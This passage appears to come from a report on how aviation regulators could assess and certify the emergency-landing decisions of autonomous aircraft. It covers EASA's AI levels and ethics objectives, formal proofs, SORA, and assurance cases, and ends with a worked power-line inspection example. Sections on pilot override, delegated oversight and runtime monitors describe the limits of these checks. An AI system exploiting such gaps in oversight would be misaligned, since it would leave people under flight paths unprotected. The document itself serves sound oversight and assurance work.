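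The override is of little use at the town boundary. If the link takes 1 second and the pilot needs 10 to understand the situation and decide, the aircraft travels 330 metres in calm air before the command arrives. The pilot would need an alert at least that far ahead of the point where the monitor must switch. The applicant also has to test that the override works in every phase of flight, since the search-and-rescue drones described earlier did not respond to some attempts to take control during take-off.

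The pilot must also be able to recognise the mistake. LeClair and colleagues expect pilots to correct a false activation reliably in clear daylight, but in cloud they must first check it against other sources of information, which uses up the safety margin. A remote pilot sees only what the link delivers, so their situation is usually closer to flying in cloud.

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, understood what was happening and radioed three times for the student to recover. The automatic system pulled the F-16 up during the third call. A remote pilot with working controls could have tried to recover the aircraft, but would have had the same few seconds to act.

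Links also tend to fail when pilots most need them, such as after an electrical fault or when the aircraft descends behind a ridge. Suppose pilots catch nine in ten bad choices when they have a link and enough time. If one or the other is missing in half of all cases, they catch only 45 per cent overall. An applicant should therefore claim credit for the override only in emergencies where tests show that the pilot would have had both. One aim of NASA's EVAA project is to fly unpiloted aircraft without any link, and an applicant could claim no credit for the override on those flights.

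## What aviation regulators ask for now

Neither the FAA nor EASA, its European counterpart, requires an aircraft to follow the 2013 rule to be approved. An applicant who wanted credit for following it would have to fit the evidence into provisions that regulators wrote for other purposes. The proof about the decision program would fit fairly well, but the ranking of harms has no obvious place in those provisions.

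### EASA's levels of AI

EASA's 2024 guidance (Issue 02) sorts AI systems into six levels by how much authority the user keeps. The table applies these levels to the low-fuel landing.

| Level | What the system does | Authority of the person | In the low-fuel landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full | Highlights fields on the remote pilot's screen |
| 1B | Helps to make a decision | Full | Recommends the road |
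| 2A | Decides and acts, while the person can check every decision | Full | Turns towards the road, and the pilot can cancel |
| 2B | Decides and acts with some independence | Partial | Runs the search and approach while the pilot supervises |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts the person when necessary | Limited | Lands on the road unless the alerted pilot overrides it |
| 3B | Decides and acts alone | None | Lands on the road with nobody watching |

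EASA (2026) also describes a Level 0, for systems that process information in the background with no link to a decision.

A system's level doesn't change during a flight and reflects the most that the system can do. An applicant in doubt should assume the higher level. So an aircraft that a remote pilot supervises on 99 flights out of 100, but that must land by itself if the link fails, would presumably be Level 3B. The 2013 rule matters most at Level 3, because at the lower levels a person can still reject a bad choice in time.

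### Proposals for Levels 1 to 3

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, they cover only Level 1 and 2 systems that use supervised or unsupervised learning. EASA intends to add reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and knowledge-based systems later.

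Comments closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had yet to respond to them. EASA's second proposal, planned for 2026, was also still to come. It will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

The proposals are EASA's response to the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. The Act affects aircraft indirectly, through Article 108, which amended the EU's main aviation law so that EASA must incorporate the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation rules. Those requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the system. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. EASA's timetable matters more to an aircraft manufacturer, since the requirements will affect its design through the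 aviation rules.

On 3 June 2026, EASA released a draft of its next guidance, Proposed Issue 03, for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit statements) and Level 3, including flights with no person present. This is the first EASA guidance aimed at the kind of aircraft the 2013 rule describes, but it isn't binding. EASA is basing its rulemaking on Issue 02, which stops at Level 2, according to the terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. An applicant with a Level 3 aircraft therefore has no finished European AI standard to meet.

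### Whether the decision program counts as AI

Issue 02 classifies only systems that contain a machine-learning model, and it leaves out any task the applicant has given to a subsystem without one. If an aircraft uses a learned detector to find people and a hand-written program to choose where to land, the choice of landing site falls outside the classification. The applicant could even argue that the detector only analyses information and belongs at the bottom of the scale, although nobody is there to check what it reports.

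Proposed Issue 03 might close this gap. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, explains that EASA considers symbolic AI to be a reasoning engine that draws its own inferences from a store of knowledge. A traditional program, in which a person wrote every rule and engineers can trace each one, does not count as symbolic AI.

Ethan is hard to place on either side of that line. People write its plans and rank the harms, but an interpreter works out from the current beliefs which plan applies. The smart home that would not evacuate is a clearer case of symbolic AI, because its fault came from inferences its designers had not foreseen.

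The classification changes what evidence is needed. Under the draft, the evidence for symbolic AI must address whether its knowledge is correct and complete. Checking a ranking of harms this way could reveal that the order is reversed or a concern is missing, so it would be useful for a regulator to do this however the applicant classifies the program.

The draft's general approach suits the decision program less well than the detector. EASA accepts that nobody can check everything a learning or reasoning system might do, so it asks applicants to declare the conditions in which the system will operate and to manage the remaining uncertainty. That is sensible for a detector, but engineers can check a small decision program against every combination of labels, and a regulator shouldn't accept less just because the guidance doesn't require it. Declared conditions also offer weak protection in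 an emergency, since a failed engine may bring the aircraft down over land it was never meant to cross.

At Level 3, the draft offers two alternatives to monitoring by a pilot. Under remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert, and under delegated oversight, an independent system on the aircraft's side does the monitoring. EASA designed both to meet the AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight, although a machine carries out the delegated oversight.

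A runtime monitor could presumably serve as the delegated overseer for limits such as the edge of a town, but it could not detect whether a safer field had been available. To do that, the overseer would have to search for options and compare them itself, which would require a second planner and a second decision program with their own ranking of harms.

The draft would also let an applicant claim a "net safety benefit". If the AI makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower the required level of assurance by one step, except for the most catastrophic failures. This gives useful credit to software that finds landing sites better than pilots do, but an overall measure could hide dangerous choices that the aircraft did not need to make.

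### The ethics objectives and the low-fuel landing

EASA requires a separate ethics-based assessment, which seems the natural place to rank harms. Issue 02 sets eight objectives for it. The first is to carry out the assessment, with seven suggested headings adapted from an EU expert group's work. The table covers the other seven objectives.

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| ET-02 | Ensure that users do not become over-reliant on the system or attached to it, and that it does not manipulate them |
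| ET-03 | Comply with data protection law |
| ET-04 | Avoid unfair bias that could affect performance and safety |
| ET-05 | Tell users that they are dealing with AI and whether it records their data |
| ET-06 | Assess and reduce environmental harm |
| ET-07 | Identify new skills that users need |
| ET-08 | Assess the risk that users lose skills, and train them to prevent it |

None of the objectives in the table concerns a choice between harms. If somebody entered an aircraft's ranking in reverse order, so that it would land among people rather than on an empty road, the aircraft could still meet every objective, including those on people's emotional attachment to it, personal data and operator training.

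Two objectives are related to this subject, but an applicant could address both without saying whom the aircraft would put at risk first. The bias objective would apply if the detector missed people more often in one district than in another. The environmental objective covers, among other things, whether using the system could affect people's health and physical integrity.

The assessment mostly protects people who work with the system. So does an earlier objective in Issue 02, under which the applicant should document how it took account of "end users' inputs" and involve their representatives from planning to approval. End users include remote pilots but not bystanders, such as somebody having a picnic in the landing field.

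EASA is taking slightly broader requirements into rulemaking. *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, Waller's slides inviting comments on the 2025 proposal, again lists bias and attachment, and adds that a Level 2 system and its planned use must not have "socially unacceptable characteristics". A ranking that put roads above people would surely count as one. But the phrase is vague, and an applicant and a regulator could disagree about whether a less obvious ranking was socially unacceptable. The requirement also applies only at Level 2, where a person can still step in.

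EASA has a reason to leave harm out of the ethics assessment, because its safety assessment deals with harm. The safety assessment covers what can fail, how bad the result would be and how likely it is, so it would identify a detector that often missed people. But software could choose the worse of two dangerous sites without any failure, by doing exactly what its designers specified. This matters less at Levels 1 and 2, where the person in charge uses their own judgment about what to protect first. At Level 3 that person may be absent, so the final version of Issue 03 should include an objective covering who approved the ranking of harms and how the applicant tested it.

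### What aviation professionals told EASA

EASA has surveyed aviation professionals about the ethics of AI, but it did not ask them about such choices. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports the survey, which ran for three weeks, closed in January 2024 and had 231 valid respondents. Each respondent rated eight imagined uses of AI from 1 to 7 for comfort, trust and acceptance. The average was 4.4, slightly above the midpoint of 4, and trust scored lowest, at 4.28.

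In the scenario closest to the 2013 rule, an AI system took over from the pilot and abandoned a difficult landing. It scored 4.27 for acceptance, which Berlenga interprets as difficulty taking a position. The lowest-rated scenario was an AI system that replaced air traffic controllers, who expected to lose the skills they would need if it failed. Remote pilots who rarely fly by hand would have the same problem, which is another reason to be cautious about relying on them to override the system.

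Of the 231 respondents, 171 (74 per cent) rejected at least one of the eight uses, although the report's summary gives the share as two thirds. Opinion was much firmer on regulation. In the six scenarios where the survey asked about it, between 80.5 and 98.3 per cent of respondents wanted rules, according to Waller.

These results are weak evidence of what an aircraft should protect first. Respondents needed a link to AI, EASA recruited them partly through its own AI community, and about three quarters worked directly with the technology. The study treated AI as a tool and set aside the idea of AI as a moral agent. EASA plans a second survey, of the general public, which would be a good opportunity to ask people who live under flight paths about roads, power lines and crowded fields.

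### Who would check the evidence under Part 108

In the United States, many autonomous drones may soon need no type certificate. The FAA's proposed Part 108, published in August 2025, would allow drones of up to 1,320 pounds to fly routinely below 400 feet and out of their operators' sight. The manufacturer would test its design against FAA-accepted industry standards and declare that the design complied. The FAA could reject the declaration or inspect the manufacturer and its data, but it would not determine for itself whether the design met each requirement, which it does before issuing a type certificate.

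Congress gave the FAA 16 months from the proposal to finish the Part 108 rule, and the FAA missed that deadline on 7 December 2026. The next day, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule was still with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that had been reviewing it since 10 July.

If the final version keeps this approach, the committees that write the industry standards will largely decide whether anything like the 2013 rule applies. Manufacturers are well represented on these committees, unlike people under flight paths. Even if a standard included the rule, the company that produced the evidence would be the first to judge it. A declaration that no outsider reads would repeat the mistake that the *Alauda* investigators criticised in a British approval, which did not require anyone to examine the aircraft's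 systems in detail.

The Ethan proofs suit a declaration better than detection tests do, because they are easier to repeat. An FAA engineer with the manufacturer's code and environment model could rerun the proofs in a couple of minutes. Repeating a detection test over real fields, with people in brown coats lying in them, would take weeks and need funding. If the FAA can examine only a few things itself, it should focus on the planner and the detector, and just rerun the proofs.

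The proposal would also give drones priority, in some circumstances, over manned aircraft that don't broadcast their position electronically. According to Ryan, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association objects and wants drones to detect and avoid other aircraft whether or not they broadcast. The association's position fits the 2013 rule better, since a collision is just as dangerous when the drone has priority. A drone that can detect only broadcasting aircraft also has no belief about one ahead that doesn't broadcast, so it could fly straight on and still comply with a rule about its beliefs.

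### Where formal proof already earns credit

For aircraft that do need a type certificate, regulators already accept proofs about software. The American standards body RTCA published the main software standard, DO-178C, in 2011. It sets five levels according to how serious a failure would be. At Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, the applicant has to meet 71 objectives for planning, writing and checking the software. Level D has 26 objectives, and Level E has none. A decision program that could send an aircraft into a crowd would belong at or near Level A.

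A supplement, DO-333, explains how formal methods such as model checking can meet some of these objectives. The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as proved when the property might be false. The applicant must also justify the assumptions behind each proof. A proof can replace many of the usual reviews and tests, but engineers must still test the software on the type of computer the aircraft uses. The FAA and EASA both recognise the supplement. Airbus earned credit this way before the supplement existed, by proving properties of some A380 software instead of testing each unit.

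The Ethan proof would fit here after a good deal of work. A fault in Agent Java PathFinder could hide a fault in the decision program, so the applicant would have to qualify the checker as a tool. Ethan programs run on an interpreter written in Java, so the applicant would also need evidence for the interpreter and the Java system beneath it. Finally, the applicant would have to address the beliefs that the researchers added for verification, because under DO-178C every piece of code should trace back to a requirement.

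The standard's main limitation is that it takes the requirements as given, so it would not catch requirements that ranked harms in reverse order. Under ARP4754B, a companion standard for whole systems, the applicant is expected to show that the requirements are correct and complete. Scenarios with agreed answers would be good evidence for this, but ARP4754B does not specify whose agreement counts. Engineers normally use it to settle questions such as how fast a valve should close.

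### Evidence graded by risk

Regulators ask some drone operators for less evidence than this. In Europe, operators usually use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for operations that are too risky for the simplest rules but don't need full certification. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed the method and published version 2.5 in 2024.

The applicant works out a ground risk class from the aircraft's size and speed and the number of people below. An aircraft up to 3 metres across, flying at up to 35 metres per second, is in class 3 over land with fewer than 5 people per square kilometre and in class 6 over a suburb with up to 5,000. The applicant then combines the class with the risk of meeting other aircraft to get a level from I to VI. If the risk of meeting other aircraft is low, the rural flight is at level II and the suburban one at level V.

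The level determines how robust each safety measure must be. A measure's robustness is the lower of two ratings, one for how well it works and one for how good the evidence for it is. The evidence has three grades, from a declaration to an independent check, and Guerin and colleagues modelled their levels for landing-site software on these grades. In the EU, aircraft for levels V and VI also need a type certificate.

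Grading the required evidence by risk saves effort where little can go wrong. But a flight over farmland can end in the low-fuel landing just as a suburban one can, and for the farmland flight the applicant might have to do little more than state that it meets the requirements. That may be enough to limit harm per flight hour, but it doesn't show that the aircraft takes the least bad option.

Guerin and colleagues complained that the 2019 version of SORA gave no credit for an aircraft's ability to pick a safe landing site, and they proposed adding such a credit. Version 2.5 lets an applicant lower the ground risk class by one if the operation includes watching the ground and steering away from people. This comes close to rewarding what the 2013 rule requires, although it concerns the planned flight more than the emergency.

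### Britain and international flights

Britain introduced its own version of SORA in April 2025. CAA-approved organisations can assess a drone's technical evidence, so somebody other than the manufacturer reads it. This seems better than a declaration alone, provided the assessors include people who can follow a formal proof.

The CAA's strategy for AI applies the British government's five principles, which cover safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to contest a decision. These principles are too general to determine where an aircraft should land. The last one might help a farmer to challenge a landing afterwards, but nobody could contest the decision during the 90 seconds the aircraft takes to make it.

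The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency that sets common standards for flights across borders. Under Article 8 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that founded ICAO, an aircraft without a pilot needs special permission from each country it flies over. ICAO's standards for unmanned aircraft are written for aircraft with a remote pilot. ICAO defines an autonomous aircraft as one that does not allow a pilot to intervene, and in its 2011 circular on unmanned aircraft it left autonomous aircraft out of its plans for shared airspace. An applicant who proved everything about an aircraft's choices would therefore still need permission from each country separately.

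### Where each kind of evidence would go

The table matches the evidence for the 2013 rule with the provision most likely to receive it.

| Evidence | Provision that could receive it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording of the rule | A special condition, or system requirements under ARP4754B | Nothing obliges the applicant to propose the rule |
| Public approval of the order of harms | None | EASA asks only for the views of end users |
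| Scenarios with agreed answers | Checks on requirements under ARP4754B | Any say over who agrees the answers |
| Proof that the decision program follows the order | DO-178C with DO-333 | Experience with rational agents |
| Comparison of the proof with simulated flight | DO-333's demand that applicants justify their assumptions | A standard for how closely the two must agree |
| Tests of the detector and planner | EASA's learning assurance | Final rules, and any rules for Level 3 |
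| Evidence that no safer option existed | None as a whole; SORA credits watching the ground | A limit on how often the aircraft may miss a safe site |
| Monitors and fallbacks | ASTM's F3269; delegated oversight in Proposed Issue 03 | A way to choose between dangerous fallbacks |
| Records of choices in flight | EASA's objectives on recording data | A duty to record the options the aircraft rejected |
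| The remote pilot's override | EASA's provisions on human oversight | Anything to rely on when the link fails |

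## Joining the evidence into one case and deciding on it

No existing provision covers all of this evidence, so the applicant has to combine it. Engineers usually do this with an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use, with evidence attached to each claim. Most are about safety. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted them after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and regulators in aviation, defence and healthcare often consult one before approving a system.

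### Claims, evidence and doubt

An assurance case starts with a top claim, such as "this aircraft is acceptably safe to inspect this power line". The applicant divides it into smaller claims and explains the division, for instance by arguing that the smaller claims cover every known hazard. The applicant keeps dividing until a test report, a proof or other evidence can support each claim directly, and also states the assumptions made and the conditions in which each claim applies.

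Many engineers draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Rectangles hold claims, circles hold evidence, and a small diamond marks a claim that isn't fully supported yet, so a regulator short of time could look for the diamonds first.

*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2023) describes the support that such a case provides as defeasible, meaning that new evidence can overturn it. A reviewer can doubt the evidence, for example if engineers tested the wrong camera, or the way the applicant divided the claims. Suppose an applicant divides "the aircraft takes a dangerous option only when it has no safer one" into a claim about the decision program and a claim about the planner. Both of these could be true and the top claim still false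 if the aircraft took off with too little fuel.

### NASA's Swift case

Denney, Pai and Pohl built part of a safety case for the Swift, an electric unmanned aircraft from NASA's Ames Research Center, in *Automating the Generation of Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases* (2011). They wrote the upper part by hand. Its top claim was that the aircraft is safe for a given site, weather conditions, mission and configuration. From there they worked down through the hazards of descent, the avionics and the autopilot to the calculations that set the ailerons and elevators, the surfaces that roll and pitch the aircraft.

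From that point, a tool called AutoCert traced each output back through the code to the values it depended on, and produced the conditions that a theorem prover would have to prove. Another program turned this reasoning into claims in the same notation and attached them to the hand-written part. A reader can therefore follow the argument from a hazard down to a line of code, and engineers can regenerate the generated part when the code changes. The assumptions are also visible. AutoCert assumes that the library functions work, so the case has to point to an inspection or test of each one.

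The tool generated 152 of the 220 claims, or 69 per cent, and those 152 all concerned two calculations that take up 51 lines of code. The case contained claims about only two of the 14 hazards and one of the six high-level safety requirements. These gaps are not a fault in the work, because Denney and colleagues wanted to demonstrate only one complete slice of a case. But a case for an autonomous aircraft could easily become just as lopsided. A tool could generate thousands of claims from a proof about the decision program, while the planner, which is much more likely to be wrong, got a handful. A regulator should therefore count how many hazards have no claims rather than how many claims the case contains.

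Denney and colleagues also tried to measure doubt. For the claim that the autopilot correctly calculates the angle at which the wing meets the air, they rated their confidence in the sensor, the formula, the proof and the argument itself. The ratings included 0.9 for the proof and 0.9 for the sensor's calibration, and the resulting confidence in the claim was about 0.73. This shows how much doubt can remain about a claim even when confidence in its proof is rated "very high".

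However, Denney and colleagues' method of combining the ratings is questionable because it averages them. If confidence in the proof were 0.9 and confidence in the formula 0.1, the average would be 0.5, even though a proof that the code matches a wrong formula is worth very little. If the ratings are probabilities, the chance that both are right can't exceed 0.1. They acknowledge that the weights need more justification and that a starting figure is hard to choose when it rests only on somebody's judgement.

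The Swift's hazard analysis also covers failure of the probe that measures airspeed, after which a backup autopilot eventually puts the aircraft into a controlled spiral to the ground. In a safety case this counts as a mitigation, presumably because it keeps the aircraft inside the test range, and the argument can leave out whether the aircraft had a better option. Under the 2013 rule the spiral is a dangerous option, so the applicant would have to show that the aircraft had nothing better.

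### The York pattern for ethical acceptability

Porter and colleagues at York have extended the method from safety to ethics. They regard safety as one part of ethics, since avoiding harm is an ethical aim. Their pattern is a template that an applicant can fill in for a particular system. Its top claim is that using the system for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable. They define this to mean that the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it.

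Three arguments each produce a table of the groups affected. The first covers who benefits, the second who bears the remaining risk of harm, and the third whose autonomy the system constrains, for instance by misleading people or leaving them unable to stop it. A fourth argument, about fairness, compares the three tables. Transparency supports all four, because nobody can judge the claims without relevant and truthful information about the system and the decisions behind it.

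Under the fairness argument, no group may bear only risk, and a group that bears risk for a minimal benefit must get more benefit or compensation. If the applicant can't arrange this, Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that nobody should deploy the system. The system also must not entrench existing inequalities. Specialists and affected people, or their representatives, discuss the distribution of risks and benefits and adjust it until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. An independent person, such as an ethicist, attends to keep the richest party from getting its way.

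The York pattern also considers whether the people who bear a risk benefit from it, which a safety argument does not. Suppose an aircraft inspects power lines above a village that gets its electricity from another network. The risk per flight hour may be well within the limit, but the villagers bear it and get nothing in return. A safety case could pass without mentioning them, but the York pattern would require the company to move the route or offer them something.

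The order of harms also fits naturally into the pattern under autonomy, where the applicant must show that the system responds to the features of a situation that the people affected would want it to respond to. In Porter and colleagues' example, a lone passenger in a driverless taxi at night might not want it to stop for a drunken stag party. For an aircraft, a ranking of harms approved by people under the flight path would be good evidence for the equivalent claim. Nobody can ask everyone along a long route for consent, but Porter and colleagues accept that a trustworthy regulator may give it on their behalf.

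The pattern would not satisfy the 2013 rule on its own, because it concerns the decision to deploy a system. An applicant could complete it without proving that the software follows any ranking. Porter and colleagues illustrated it only with an imaginary taxi service, and they say researchers must still work out how to measure non-physical harms and constraints on autonomy.

### Different evidence for each layer

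An assurance case also needs the right kind of evidence for each claim. Fisher and colleagues suggest dividing an autonomous system into three layers and matching the evidence to each layer. The table applies their framework to an emergency landing.

| Layer | What it does in the landing | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Senses the surroundings, holds the glide and steers to the site | Proofs about the control system, simulation, flight tests |
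| Rules | Follows the Rules of the Air and set procedures | Model checking, runtime monitors, software tests |
| Principles | Decides what to do when the rules run out or need breaking | Model checking of explicit reasoning, or scenarios if the reasoning is not explicit |

The division prevents evidence about one layer from being counted as evidence about another. Ten thousand hours of smooth flight provide a lot of evidence about reactions but almost no evidence about principles, because the aircraft may never have had to break a rule. Fisher and colleagues also warn that a runtime monitor is unsuitable where even one violation would be unacceptable, since it may detect the violation only as it happens. They knew of no proposals for testing the principles layer when they wrote, but Dennis and Fisher have since suggested using scenarios with agreed answers.

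Mistakes can still arise where the layers interact. The principles layer relies on beliefs that come from detectors in the reactions layer, so the applicant has to trace every belief behind a choice back to the sensor that produced it. The applicant also needs evidence that the software switches from following rules to weighing harms while the aircraft can still reach a safe site.

### Examining software as a pilot is examined

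Since the software replaces a pilot, a regulator could examine it like one. Fisher and colleagues propose starting from what a pilot's licence tests and working out how to test the same things in software. Simulation can check physical skills, such as the fine adjustments of a landing. A written exam works for testing people's knowledge because their memory is limited and they have to reason about the subject, but software could memorise the answers without being able to use them. The examiner should therefore set scenarios in which the software has to apply what it knows.

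The exam covers ethical understanding. If an unmanned aircraft is about to crash, a good remote pilot tells air traffic control that the aircraft will cross a forbidden boundary into an unpopulated area, then flies it there. Keeping to the boundary and crashing into a populated area would be unacceptable. If the software ranks such priorities explicitly, engineers can verify the ranking. Otherwise, the examiner has to rely on scenarios.

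The proposal is most useful for abilities that examiners never test in human pilots, such as noticing a wing coming off or recognising that a strange noise is bad the first time they hear it. Fisher and colleagues mention a flight on which an engine exploded and set off a large number of apparently unrelated alerts. The pilot realised what had happened and landed safely. Developers have to design each of these abilities into the software, and the applicant has to provide evidence for them. However, the examiner does not need to assess software for impulsiveness or a big ego.

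Passing the exam is weak evidence that software will handle other emergencies. An examiner can infer a good deal about a person's landings from watching a few, because people who can do one difficult thing sensibly can usually do similar ones. Software may handle 50 emergencies perfectly but fail the next because of a shadow. By the usual rule for rare failures, 50 passes only show that the failure rate is probably below 6 per cent. But engineers can run software through the exam thousands of times and inspect its reasoning. The licence is therefore more useful as a source of claims for the assurance case, which proofs and large numbers of trials can then support.

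### A short case for an inspection aircraft

Suppose an electricity company wants to inspect its power lines with a small fixed-wing aircraft. The route is mostly farmland but passes two villages, and the aircraft flies it at a height of 120 metres in daylight and in winds of up to 25 knots. A remote pilot supervises, but the link drops out in the valleys. The aircraft has one emergency-landing rule: *if it cannot reach its base, it lands at a site that no other site in reach beats, comparing excess risk to people first, then to critical infrastructure, then to other property, then to itself.*

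The top claim is that, apart from a tolerated rate of misses, the aircraft makes a dangerous landing on this route and in these conditions only when a competent pilot would have found nothing safer. Six sub-claims support it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence offered | Finding that should stop or limit approval |
|---|---|---|
| The order of harms is the intended one | Public consultation, scenarios with agreed answers | Refuse if the program gets an agreed scenario wrong, or if only the company approved the upper ranks |
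| The decision program follows the order | Proof for every combination of labels, checks on deliberately faulty programs | Refuse if the proof is incomplete or a faulty program passes |
| The aircraft carries out the choice | Comparison of model, simulator and flight | Refuse if it ignores a landing command; restrict the wind limit if it drifts off the site |
| The sensors and planner find the safe sites | Detection tests, randomly drawn emergencies, comparison with pilots | Restrict to terrain where the planner misses every safe site in at most 1 in 50 emergencies that have one |
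| A safe site stays in reach | Fuel and route checks, runtime monitor | Remove any stretch with a gap of more than two minutes |
| The records would expose a bad choice | Replays of recorded flights | Refuse if a replay does not reproduce the choice |

The regulator should refuse approval if a fault could affect any flight, as a reversed ranking would. It should restrict approval if the fault depends on the place or the weather, since a planner that performs poorly near houses may work well over wheat fields. The ranking needs particular care in this case because the company owns the power lines and might favor giving them too much protection.

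All six sub-claims have to hold. If the regulator is 95 per cent sure of each, and its doubts about them are independent, it can be only about 74 per cent sure of all six. Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from 70 to 95 per cent, depending on how far the same mistakes would undermine several claims at once. If most of the doubt was about the planner, extra work on the proof would barely change the figure.

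Now suppose the evidence is good except in two places, near the villages and over a forest. Over farmland, the planner missed every safe landing site in 9 of 1,000 simulated emergencies. This supports a failure rate below 1.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, which is inside the limit of 2 per cent. Near the villages, it missed every safe site in 31 of 400, an observed failure rate of almost 8 per cent. For three minutes over the forest, the aircraft has nowhere safe to land.

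The regulator could approve the aircraft for the farmland alone, but the boundary would have to allow for how far the aircraft can glide if its engine fails. If the engine fails at 120 metres and the aircraft glides 10 metres for every metre it descends, it can travel 1.2 kilometres in still air. At a gliding speed of 20 metres per second, a 25-knot tailwind increases this to almost 2 kilometres. The approved route should therefore stay at least 2 kilometres from both villages and avoid the forest. The company can inspect the remaining lines some other way until it has a better planner.

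### Should a regulator certify choices at all?

Some people would say that this is far too elaborate and that a regulator should certify only outcomes. People on the ground care whether an aircraft hits them, not what it believed. A limit on deaths per flight hour also treats all technologies alike, whereas requiring readable reasons favours explicit programs over learned ones that might perform better.

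Outcomes come too late for the regulator to rely on them alone. Emergencies with a real choice between harms are so rare that a fleet could fly for decades with its ranking of harms reversed and still have a clean record. When an accident does happen, the outcome alone doesn't show whether it will happen again. An aircraft that landed among people because its ranking was wrong will do the same next time, and so will every other aircraft running that program, but no correction may be needed if the aircraft had no alternative. Good reasons for the aircraft's choices are not enough either, so the regulator also needs the limit on harm per flight hour.

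The aircraft will land somewhere, so if the authority refuses to approve a ranking of harms, the manufacturer will decide it. Others object to any authority approving one, because somebody's death could then be the result of official policy rather than an accident. Charisi and colleagues separate what a machine ought to do from how to make sure that it does it. Officials are well placed to answer the second question, and can take the answer to the first from the legislature and the public.

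The regulator doesn't need to settle every ethical question. Fisher and colleagues suggest separating clearly ethical and clearly unethical behaviour from behaviour on which there is no consensus. Hardly anyone thinks, for example, that an aircraft should hit a person to save a fence. Where people do disagree, the regulator can restrict the aircraft's routes instead.

Munn makes a related complaint, that ethical principles for AI are meaningless, isolated from engineering and toothless. Porter and colleagues reply, in part, that a structured case makes people define their terms and deal openly with conflicts between principles. A ranking inside a decision program answers the complaint more directly, because engineers have to build it and an aircraft that departs from it fails.

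The worry that a persuasive case can hide weak evidence is harder to dismiss. The applicant writes the case, wants it to succeed and knows where the gaps are. Even an honest document can mislead a hurried reader. The Swift hazard table has neat columns for likelihood and severity, but Denney and colleagues filled them in themselves with values that do not reflect the aircraft's actual risk, and a reader knows this only because they say so.

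Without a case, the evidence would be no stronger, and a weak test would be in a separate report, where it would be harder to see how much depended on it. The regulator can make a case harder to abuse by agreeing before testing on the findings that would lead to refusal, as in the last column of the table for the inspection aircraft. It can also check a random sample of the evidence in full and pay an independent team to argue against approval. That team should start with the planner and the detector, and ask the company which emergencies it left out.
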